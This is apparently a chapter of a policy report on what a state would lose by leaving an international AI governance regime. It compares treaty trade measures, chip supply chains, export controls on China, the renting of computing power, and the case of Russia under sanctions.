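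The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, and none has left. South Korea, which exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, joined in 1992, the year before the ban on importing products containing CFCs from non-members took effect. States also had other reasons to join and stay. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined in the next two years. Chemical companies also found substitutes for CFCs sooner and more cheaply than many had expected. A state that left today would gain little, because it no longer needs the gases it would be free to make.

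In the example, a country that leaves while the other 99 stay loses 69 units. If 35 countries leave together, each of the remaining 65 has only 64 partners inside and would do better to leave too. Real countries are not identical, so the tipping point depends on how much of the valuable trade remains inside, which for an AI regime would mean the members' share of chip supply. One important supplier could therefore undermine the threat by leaving alone, even though a hundred states that make no chips could leave without weakening it.

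### Nuclear supply

Article IV of the NPT promises states that give up nuclear weapons the fullest possible exchange of equipment and materials for peaceful nuclear uses. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless the IAEA applies safeguards. These are inspections and accounting that check for military use.

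Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country outside the treaty could still buy a reactor if it accepted safeguards, such as inspections, at that plant, even if it refused them at its other nuclear facilities. In 1992, when the treaty had been in force for 22 years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting states, agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The supplier states thus created most of the penalty for being outside the treaty without amending its text.

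Some suppliers also reserve the right to take back what they have delivered. Since 1978 American law has required this right in new nuclear cooperation agreements with states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states. The United States can demand the return of material and equipment, and of any plutonium produced with them, if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. Leaving the NPT could trigger this right, because the usual safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the treaty. In 2009 UN Security Council Resolution 1887 encouraged all suppliers to require a similar right as a condition of export.

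No supplier has used a return right against a state that left the NPT. North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal, had little left for anyone to reclaim. Repossession would also be difficult. A supplier could ship unused fuel home, but a reactor that has been running for years is radioactive and fixed in concrete. Stopping the supply of fuel and spare parts would be much easier, and India's experience gives some idea of how much that would harm a state.

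### India outside the system

India never joined the NPT, which it regards as discriminatory because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, but it built its early nuclear industry with foreign help. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water. American companies built two power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and the US government promised to supply them with enriched uranium for thirty years. Canadian engineers were helping to build two more in Rajasthan.

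On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called the test peaceful. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the US Congress required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused, and American fuel deliveries to Tarapur stopped after 1980.

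The embargo did not cut off all of India's fuel. France took over the supply for Tarapur in 1982 with Washington's agreement, and China and Russia later sent fuel as well. But India had to develop most of its other nuclear technology itself. It completed the second Rajasthan reactor without Canadian help, thirteen years after construction began, compared with eight years for the first. It built its own plants to produce heavy water, which the Canadian design uses to sustain the reaction and carry away heat. Indian engineers then copied and adapted that design for a series of small reactors.

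In 1984, ten years into the embargo, Indian planners set a target of 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. They presumably allowed for India's isolation, but the country reached less than 3,000. Short budgets and slow construction must explain part of the shortfall.

The uranium shortage of the 2000s is easier to attribute to the embargo. India's ore is poor, its mines fell behind demand, and it could not import uranium for most of its reactors. The reactors ran at about 90 per cent of capacity in 2002–03, but at only about 50 per cent in 2008–09. Installed capacity was then 4,120 megawatts, so running at 80 per cent would have generated some 11 billion more kilowatt-hours that year. That was a serious loss for the nuclear programme, but it equalled only about 1.5 per cent of India's electricity, most of which came from coal.

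The suppliers readmitted India because the United States wanted it as a partner. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a deal in July 2005. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under permanent safeguards and to maintain its moratorium on testing. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full safeguards. The group decides by consensus, and several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, dropped their objections under heavy American pressure. India soon began buying uranium from France, Russia and Kazakhstan. By 2011–12 its nuclear output had more than doubled, partly because new reactors had opened.

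India was largely excluded from nuclear trade for 34 years, then returned to it without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. Although India had never been a member, a state that left the treaty to build weapons would face much the same embargo. That state might also expect the embargo to end once it became useful enough to a major supplier. India's most valuable gain from staying outside the treaty was its nuclear arsenal, which its governments evidently thought was worth the lost electricity.

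### Have trade measures prevented exit?

If the prospect of losing trade keeps states in treaties, treaties with trade measures should lose fewer members. The table compares six arms and environmental treaties. The last column counts lawful withdrawals through November 2026, including North Korea's disputed one.

| Treaty | Trade with non-parties | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban on Schedules 1 and 2; certificates for Schedule 3 | 0 |
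| Montreal Protocol | Ban on controlled gases and some products | 0 |
| NPT | Most nuclear supply closed to states without full safeguards | 1 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No special restriction | 0 |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines | No special restriction | 5 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | No special restriction | 1 |

The treaties with trade measures have lost one member in total and the others have lost six, but this is weak evidence that trade measures keep states from leaving. European states worried about Russia made all six of those exits. Lithuania made two of them, leaving both the landmine convention and, in 2025, the cluster munitions convention. Most treaties never lose a member, according to Helfer's figures, so a treaty with no exits needs no special explanation.

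The Biological Weapons Convention is the most useful comparison because it resembles the CWC in subject and in its very wide membership. No party has left since it came into force in 1975. It bans giving biological weapons to anyone, but it doesn't forbid members to sell ordinary biological materials or equipment to non-parties, so trade measures cannot explain why members have stayed. A state might also see little point in leaving, since the convention has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union kept its violation secret until defectors exposed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

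At least one state has left a treaty despite trade restrictions. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species requires members to demand paperwork comparable to its own when they trade wildlife with non-parties. The United Arab Emirates left in 1988 and returned in 1990. Members had already been urged to stop wildlife trade with the country because of its poor enforcement, so it had less to lose by leaving. Its return suggests that leaving brought little advantage, though one small case is not conclusive.

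The effect of trade measures is easier to see in decisions to join than in decisions to leave. The threat of lost exports probably helped persuade the United States to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention and South Korea to join the Montreal Protocol, but neither had much to gain by staying out. India accepted a long embargo because it wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons. The existing treaties give no example of a state that badly wanted a forbidden weapon and gave it up mainly to keep its access to trade.

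### What carries over to AI

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that an AI treaty with its own inspectors could follow the NPT or the CWC, and cites Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement as a direct proposal of this kind. AI chips are a better thing to withhold than scheduled chemicals, because many countries have a chemical industry but very few can make any part of an advanced AI chip. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" because it depends on physical hardware from a concentrated supply chain.

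Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention lose little business by refusing to sell sarin or thiodiglycol to outsiders. The chips that can train a dangerous AI model can also run hospital software and customer service, so cutting off a state would do great economic harm to both that state and the sellers. The sellers would still have a reason to ban chip sales, which is to stop AI developers from moving to a country outside the agreement. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade partly to prevent companies from relocating in the same way.

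Chips differ from uranium in another way that favours a state leaving the regime. A uranium embargo takes effect as reactors use up their fuel, but chips keep working for years after the last delivery, although they fall behind newer ones. A right to demand the chips back, modelled on nuclear contracts, would address this in principle, but a government that had left in order to train larger models would be unlikely to return them.

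Leaks would probably resemble those in India's case, but would also involve smugglers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand towards illicit suppliers and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. The paper cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is tiny beside the legal market, but it covers only one network over about eight months.

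*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes restricting both exports and imports. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards. Certified states could refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified ones, and could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified places. A state might have to adopt both rules to be certified itself. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager and two of the same co-authors, adds that the scheme could start with a few major players and use trade to draw in others. The scheme does not cover military and intelligence systems.

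Under the CWC's trade rules, a state can cheat while staying in the treaty and keep its trade benefits. Certification would avoid this weakness, because a state that broke the standards could lose its certificate, and its trade with it, even if it stayed in the agreement. The import ban would also put pressure on states that a chip embargo cannot. China buys few advanced American chips, but it exports manufactured goods worldwide and would have a lot to lose if the main markets refused goods that used uncertified AI.

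For the same reason, the importing states would find the ban painful to enforce. Barrett's tipping point applies here too, because a few certified states could not credibly refuse goods from most of the world's factories. Customs officers would also struggle to identify the goods. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A car designed with an uncertified AI model would look the same as any other car. An export ban on chips avoids that difficulty because the chip itself crosses the border.

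## What would a state lose if it could no longer buy advanced AI chips?

A state that left an AI regime would keep the chips in its data centres but could not buy more from members. Its loss would depend on whether anyone else could supply it and how quickly its old chips became outdated.

### From design to packaging

Nvidia and a few other companies design AI chips and pay manufacturers to make them. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* gives American firms about 85 per cent of the design stage and Chinese firms 5 per cent. The main alternative to Nvidia's chips is also American. These are Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies. *AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s.

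A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Its most important customer is TSMC of Taiwan, which by MacroPolo's count makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, therefore uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030.

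The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. According to MIRI, the dominant suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The last step is packaging, in which a plant connects the processor to the memory with thousands of tiny wires. The leading designers rely on TSMC for this as well, and Epoch AI counts TSMC's packaging capacity as one of the three critical components of an AI chip, along with advanced silicon and HBM.

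A state needs all of these steps to make a competitive chip, so its suppliers can stop it by withholding any one of them. Belfield notes that each of the goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. MIRI concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all belonged to a coalition, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right for the next several years, but the condition is demanding. If China left, the countries outside the coalition would include the only one trying to reproduce every step.

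China could retaliate against a chip embargo by withholding minerals that the other states need. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70 per cent. These include gallium, graphite and rare earths, which allied chip supply chains depend on. A mineral embargo would work more slowly than an embargo on finished chips, because buyers can hold stocks and build refineries elsewhere.

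### The chips a state keeps

Belfield's claim that stockpiled chips soon become outdated depends on how fast everyone else's computing power grows. An ageing chip does as much work as it did when new, and becomes obsolete only compared with the chips others can buy.

Suppose that a state leaves with as much computing capacity as the leading members have and then buys nothing. Each year 9 per cent of its chips fail, while the members' capacity grows by a factor g. After t years:

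**leaver's capacity as a share of members' = (0.91 ÷ g)ᵗ**

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is only a stand-in for g, because the members' largest clusters might grow faster or slower than world sales. Published failure rates are scarce, but Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough figure. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times, which is equivalent to 9 per cent of the chips a year. Some of those chips presumably worked again after a restart, so the permanent loss was probably smaller.

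| Members' capacity | Leaver's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.6 times a year | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| Grows 1.5 times a year | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| Frozen (members only replace failed chips) | 91% | 83% | 75% |

The first row uses another of Epoch AI's measures, the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the most recent year, faster than raw computing power, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. Nobody knows whether such growth can last three years, but if it did, a state that left the regime would fall behind in using AI even faster than in training it.

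Chip failures hardly matter when members are growing quickly. In the second row, the leaver would be down to 6 per cent after three years even if none of its chips failed. Stockpiling would not help much, since a state that doubled its stock of chips before it left would delay its decline by about eight months. Belfield's claim therefore holds for an agreement like his own, which lets members keep building larger systems under supervision.

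It fails for an agreement that stops members from growing. In the last row, the leaver falls behind only as its chips wear out, and half of them would still be working after seven years. Doubling its stock before leaving would keep it ahead for those seven years. MIRI argues that chips outside the coalition will gradually break down and become obsolete, but they would become obsolete slowly if nobody else was building much better ones.

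Scher and colleagues' draft agreement falls between the two cases, because it limits training but lets members keep running existing AI models. Members could still buy new chips for approved uses, so a state that left would fall behind them in the services it could offer. But it would be ahead in training as soon as it ignored the limit. For example, Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs often achieve about 40 per cent of the rated speed. On those assumptions, Horinger could reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than nine hours. After three years of chip failures, it would need about eleven hours. In a hundred days, it could complete a training run fourteen times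 the size of the one that produced GPT-4. Huawei's chips usually perform below their rating, so the real times would be longer, but still short.

The more strictly a regime limits its members, the less a state loses by being denied chips when it leaves. A strict agreement so has to deal with the chips the state already holds. That is why MIRI would require a departing state to help disable its chips before it left, and why others propose hardware locks.

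The example assumes that the leaver starts with the same capacity as the leading members, which few states could. On the second row's figures, a state that started with 5 per cent of their capacity would have about 0.25 per cent after three years. However, a government that badly wanted one very capable model could take chips away from commercial services and use all the country's chips for a single training run. If its largest run had previously used a tenth of those chips, this would make up for more than two years of falling behind, though its banks and hospitals would have less AI in the meantime.

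### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving fourfold each year, which would halve the computing power needed every six months.

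Better algorithms help a leaver reach a fixed level of capability, but they need not help it catch up with members, who benefit from them too. Suppose a dangerous ability requires ten times the effective computing power (hardware multiplied by the gain in efficiency) that the leaver and the leading members each have on the day of exit. Suppose also that the members' hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, the leaver loses 9 per cent of its chips a year, and both use the same algorithms.

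| Computing power needed halves every | Members could reach the level after | Leaver could reach it after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 months | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |

On the middle estimate, a state that leaves reaches the capability a little over a year after the members could have, although by then it has less than a tenth of their hardware. The delay is about seven months on the fastest estimate and about three years on the slowest. The factor of ten is invented, and nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would need. Still, a state that wants to lead the world in AI would lose its chance within a year or two of losing access to chips, while a state that wants a particular capability would mostly just be delayed.

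These times may be too short for a state working alone. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, a state with a fixed number of chips could gain less from new algorithms than one whose clusters keep growing. The isolated state would also have fewer chips for experiments and might lose contact with researchers abroad. MIRI's agreement, for example, would forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere.

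MIRI accepts that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years for a state with little computing power. A state that left with a large stock of chips might need less time, and it could overtake the members if they had stopped their own research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose. At Ho and colleagues' middle estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, the departing state's effective computing power would be about seventeen times higher after three years, even if it had lost a quarter of its chips.

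### American controls on China

The closest real test is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from China. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's purchases of these chips and its ability to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, says it strengthened them in October 2023. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Tighter rules on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, then interrupted the company's official exports to China.

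Since January 2026 Washington has been willing to license the stronger H200. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, American exporters must show that Chinese sales do not come at the expense of American customers, and the buyers must make the chips available for independent testing in the United States. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reported that customs disputes and American conditions were still holding up deliveries in the spring. Beijing was also urging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. These reversals matter for judging American resolve, and they mean that China has never faced a single, consistent embargo.

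The rule of 16 November 2026 on rented computing power requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later starts renting them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

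The controls have limited China's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but they draw on the same scarce memory.

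Memory is the main obstacle for Huawei. Only about 240,000 of its chips this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which suits only part of the work of running a model, and about 510,000 depend on HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or obtained illicitly from abroad. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, those firms had accumulated more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1 million to 2 million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, so stockpiling delayed the shortage by about two years. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of around 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

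China's position could improve by 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but its output would be more than half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026. That second comparison would matter more to a government that wants to reach a fixed level of capability.

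Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. Horinger, in China, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates China's current total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent from chips designed in the United States. If so, China will still depend on American chips, and be short of them, after more than four years of controls.

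The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training as China, but that leading Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. In the earlier example, a state that bought no new chips would take almost three years to fall behind by a factor of sixteen.

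Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites another measure, from Stanford's AI Index. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. That 39-point gap implies that people would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. Reports often express the gap as 2.7 per cent, but percentages mean little on this kind of scale. Arena measures which answers people like, so it may miss differences on harder or more dangerous tasks. Heffernan also reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, well behind the latest American models in cyber capabilities.

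The commercial gap is wider than either measure suggests. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free open-weight models must explain some of this gap. A shortage of chips probably also limits how many customers the Chinese firms can serve.

### Why the Chinese case is hard to interpret

China's models might be weaker if the controls had cut China off completely. Besides stockpiling memory, Chinese companies have obtained chips illicitly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power at the time, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

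Renting advanced AI chips was generally legal until this November. Before the new rule came out, the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rule should reduce that capacity if the United States enforces it, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

Licensed sales could matter more than any of these. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in one year would give it more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. The article argues against such sales, but its figure is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. The figure also roughly indicates how much China could gain by joining a regime that offered freer trade, and lose by leaving.

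Chinese developers have also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its companies do this maliciously. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in computing power would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of it. If the estimate is right, China's gap is small partly because its developers have access to models from the country that is withholding the chips. A state that left an AI regime might lose that access as well, and if members had stopped training better models, it would have nothing new to copy.

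This suggests that a well-enforced regime would hurt a state more than the controls have hurt China. China also has advantages few other states could match, including a large chip industry and developers who have had years to adapt. Even those developers have found it difficult to change hardware. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but DeepSeek gave up and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised for Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Scarcity may have pushed Chinese firms to improve their own hardware and software sooner than they otherwise would have. The 6.5 months cannot be attributed to the controls alone, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

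### Which states would lose most

A state that imports all its advanced AI chips, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, would lose almost all the chips it hoped to buy. Its existing stock would probably be small, because all countries other than the United States and China together have received less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power since 2022. It might not fully control that stock, because some of the chips in its data centres may belong to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. Those five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

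An importer could not easily turn to China instead. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not meet demand at home and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Any chips Huawei could spare would also be expensive for the computing power they provide. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's best current chip, assuming the Huawei chip sells for $20,000. But the two offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some of the work of running models. A future Chinese supplier could therefore reduce the loss for a country that only wanted to use AI long before it could help one that wanted to train leading models.

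If the agreement let members keep growing, an importer that left would almost certainly lose more than any state did in the six departures from security treaties. The loss would be smaller if the importer already had trouble buying chips as a member. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

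A state that makes some of its own advanced chips would keep a smaller supply. China is the only clear example. If the present controls stayed in place, it would have little left to lose by leaving. If the regime had first given it millions of H200s or better chips, leaving would stop further imports, but China would keep the chips it had. It would also have had more time to build up its own industry, though cheap imports might have weakened demand for Huawei's chips in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as that of the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, so extending the embargo to ordinary chips could do much more damage. Suppliers would also lose a very large market.

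A state that controls one step of the AI chip supply chain would still need the others. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines but no leading AI chips, so it would need to import the chips like most other countries. It could threaten to withhold its machines, but factories that already have them could keep producing for some time. South Korea could do harm sooner by withholding memory, which every new AI chip needs. TSMC could do harm even sooner by refusing to make or package the chips.

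The United States would have the most resources of its own to rely on. It holds nearly three-quarters of the computing power installed since 2022, dominates chip design, has a memory supplier in Micron, and hosts a TSMC plant in Arizona that already makes some advanced chips. But to keep adding computing power at close to the present rate over several years, it would still need Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. The other members would need American designs just as much. Their ability to punish the United States for leaving would depend on whether TSMC was willing to refuse orders from its largest customers.

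## What would it lose in cloud services, AI models, safety research and shared benefits?

A state that leaves an AI regime can immediately lose the computing power it rents abroad and the AI models it uses on a foreign company's servers, because the supplier can close its account. It would still have the chips it owns, and nobody can take back research that has already been published.

### Rented computing power

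A company or ministry without a data centre can rent computing power by the hour from a provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. It sends its program and data over the internet, and the program runs on chips that stay with the provider. Most countries without large data centres get much of their AI computing this way, usually from the American companies that own most of the world's supply.

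Until November 2026, American export rules largely ignored sales of computing capacity to foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that these sales were not exports because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve China.

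The new rule depends on who the final customer is. For companies based in restricted countries, the licence threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting its rentals among them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and other customers that train or provide models for such companies. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

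Members of an AI regime could use a rule of this kind to cut off a departing state by adding it to the rule's list of restricted countries. The list currently consists of Macau and the 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The departing state's companies would not escape the rule by moving the work to a third country, because it applies based on where they are headquartered.

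The limit on unlicensed rentals would be too high for a strict agreement, though. Scher and colleagues' draft would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, which 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could complete in about 39 days. A company from a state that had left could therefore exceed that cap on rented chips without a licence. A lower rental limit would stop this, but suppliers would have to check many more customers.

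The rule has other weaknesses. It covers only chips subject to American jurisdiction, and it relies on data centres abroad to identify customers who may be using front companies. The Commerce Department has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so it can still approve large rentals. The rule's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

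A provider can close an account within minutes, but governments usually allow longer. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence. In an AI regime, a notice period would give the departing state's banks and hospitals some time to retrieve their data and move their software elsewhere. The state could build a data centre at home, but that requires chips, which it would be losing at the same time. Losing both chips and cloud services is worse than the sum of the two losses, because a country can normally use one to make up for a shortage of the other.

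### Russia after February 2022

Russia has lost both chip supplies and cloud services, though it had not left any AI agreement. Other governments acted because it invaded Ukraine. Nvidia stopped supplying it almost immediately and TSMC also ended supplies, according to RFE/RL (2025). To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy* reports that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan promptly joined the American ban on high-tech exports. Cloud providers took longer. Microsoft and Oracle suspended operations in Russia, according to the Indian think tank Gateway House, but Microsoft at first stopped only new sales. Many Russian companies kept its cloud services until EU sanctions forced it to cut them off in 2024.

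Russia had two serious AI developers when the embargo began. Sber, the country's largest bank, and Yandex, its largest internet company, had released language models before ChatGPT appeared, according to bne IntelliNews' *Sanctions isolate Russia's tech sector, but market consolidation fuels profits*. They have since fallen behind. In November 2024 Sber presented GigaChat MAX, which scored 80 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (Dubow, 2025) points out that American models had reached that level more than a year earlier. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in March 2023.

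In 2026 Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which were as far behind American ones. He blamed a lack of computing power and expected the gap to last, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. That would put Russia about a year behind America, a surprisingly short lag for a country with so few advanced chips. Gref may be flattering Sber's own models, and Russian developers can also build on models that others publish. The online bank T-Bank, for example, based its language models on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

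The chip shortage is severe. An expert with inside knowledge of Sber told RFE/RL that the company had gathered about 9,000 graphics processors (the type of chip most AI work uses) since the invasion. That number is unverified, but it is only a little more than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Kommersant reports that a breakdown can mean replacing a whole machine, because the manufacturer no longer provides support. Owners must therefore buy spare machines or lose some capacity. A state under embargo might lose its chips faster than the 9 per cent a year assumed in the earlier examples.

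Russian companies have nevertheless gone on adopting AI. Their use of rented graphics processors in the first half of 2026 was about six times what it had been a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. The most common chip among the companies surveyed was the A4000, an Nvidia workstation card that is far too weak for training a leading model. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) gives the shares of text that different models processed on Yandex's business platform in the same six months:

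| Model | Developer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's own models | Yandex, Russia | 54% |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI, United States | 7.5% |

The three foreign families have open-weight models, which Yandex can run on its own machines without the developers' permission. These families account for 42 per cent of the total, and one comes from an American company whose online services Russians cannot officially use.

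Some Russian providers have gained from the embargo. BTW Media's *Yandex Cloud and the margin politics of Russian compute* argues that demand for Yandex Cloud is stronger because its customers can no longer easily choose a Western competitor. These gains come at the customers' expense, so they do not mean that Russia as a whole is better off.

Gateway House argues that Russia's AI sector should have collapsed but did not, citing a market worth $6.3 billion in 2025. The bne IntelliNews article on the AI race gives a figure of $318 million for AI software alone that year. The two estimates must cover very different things, and neither shows how large the market would have been without sanctions.

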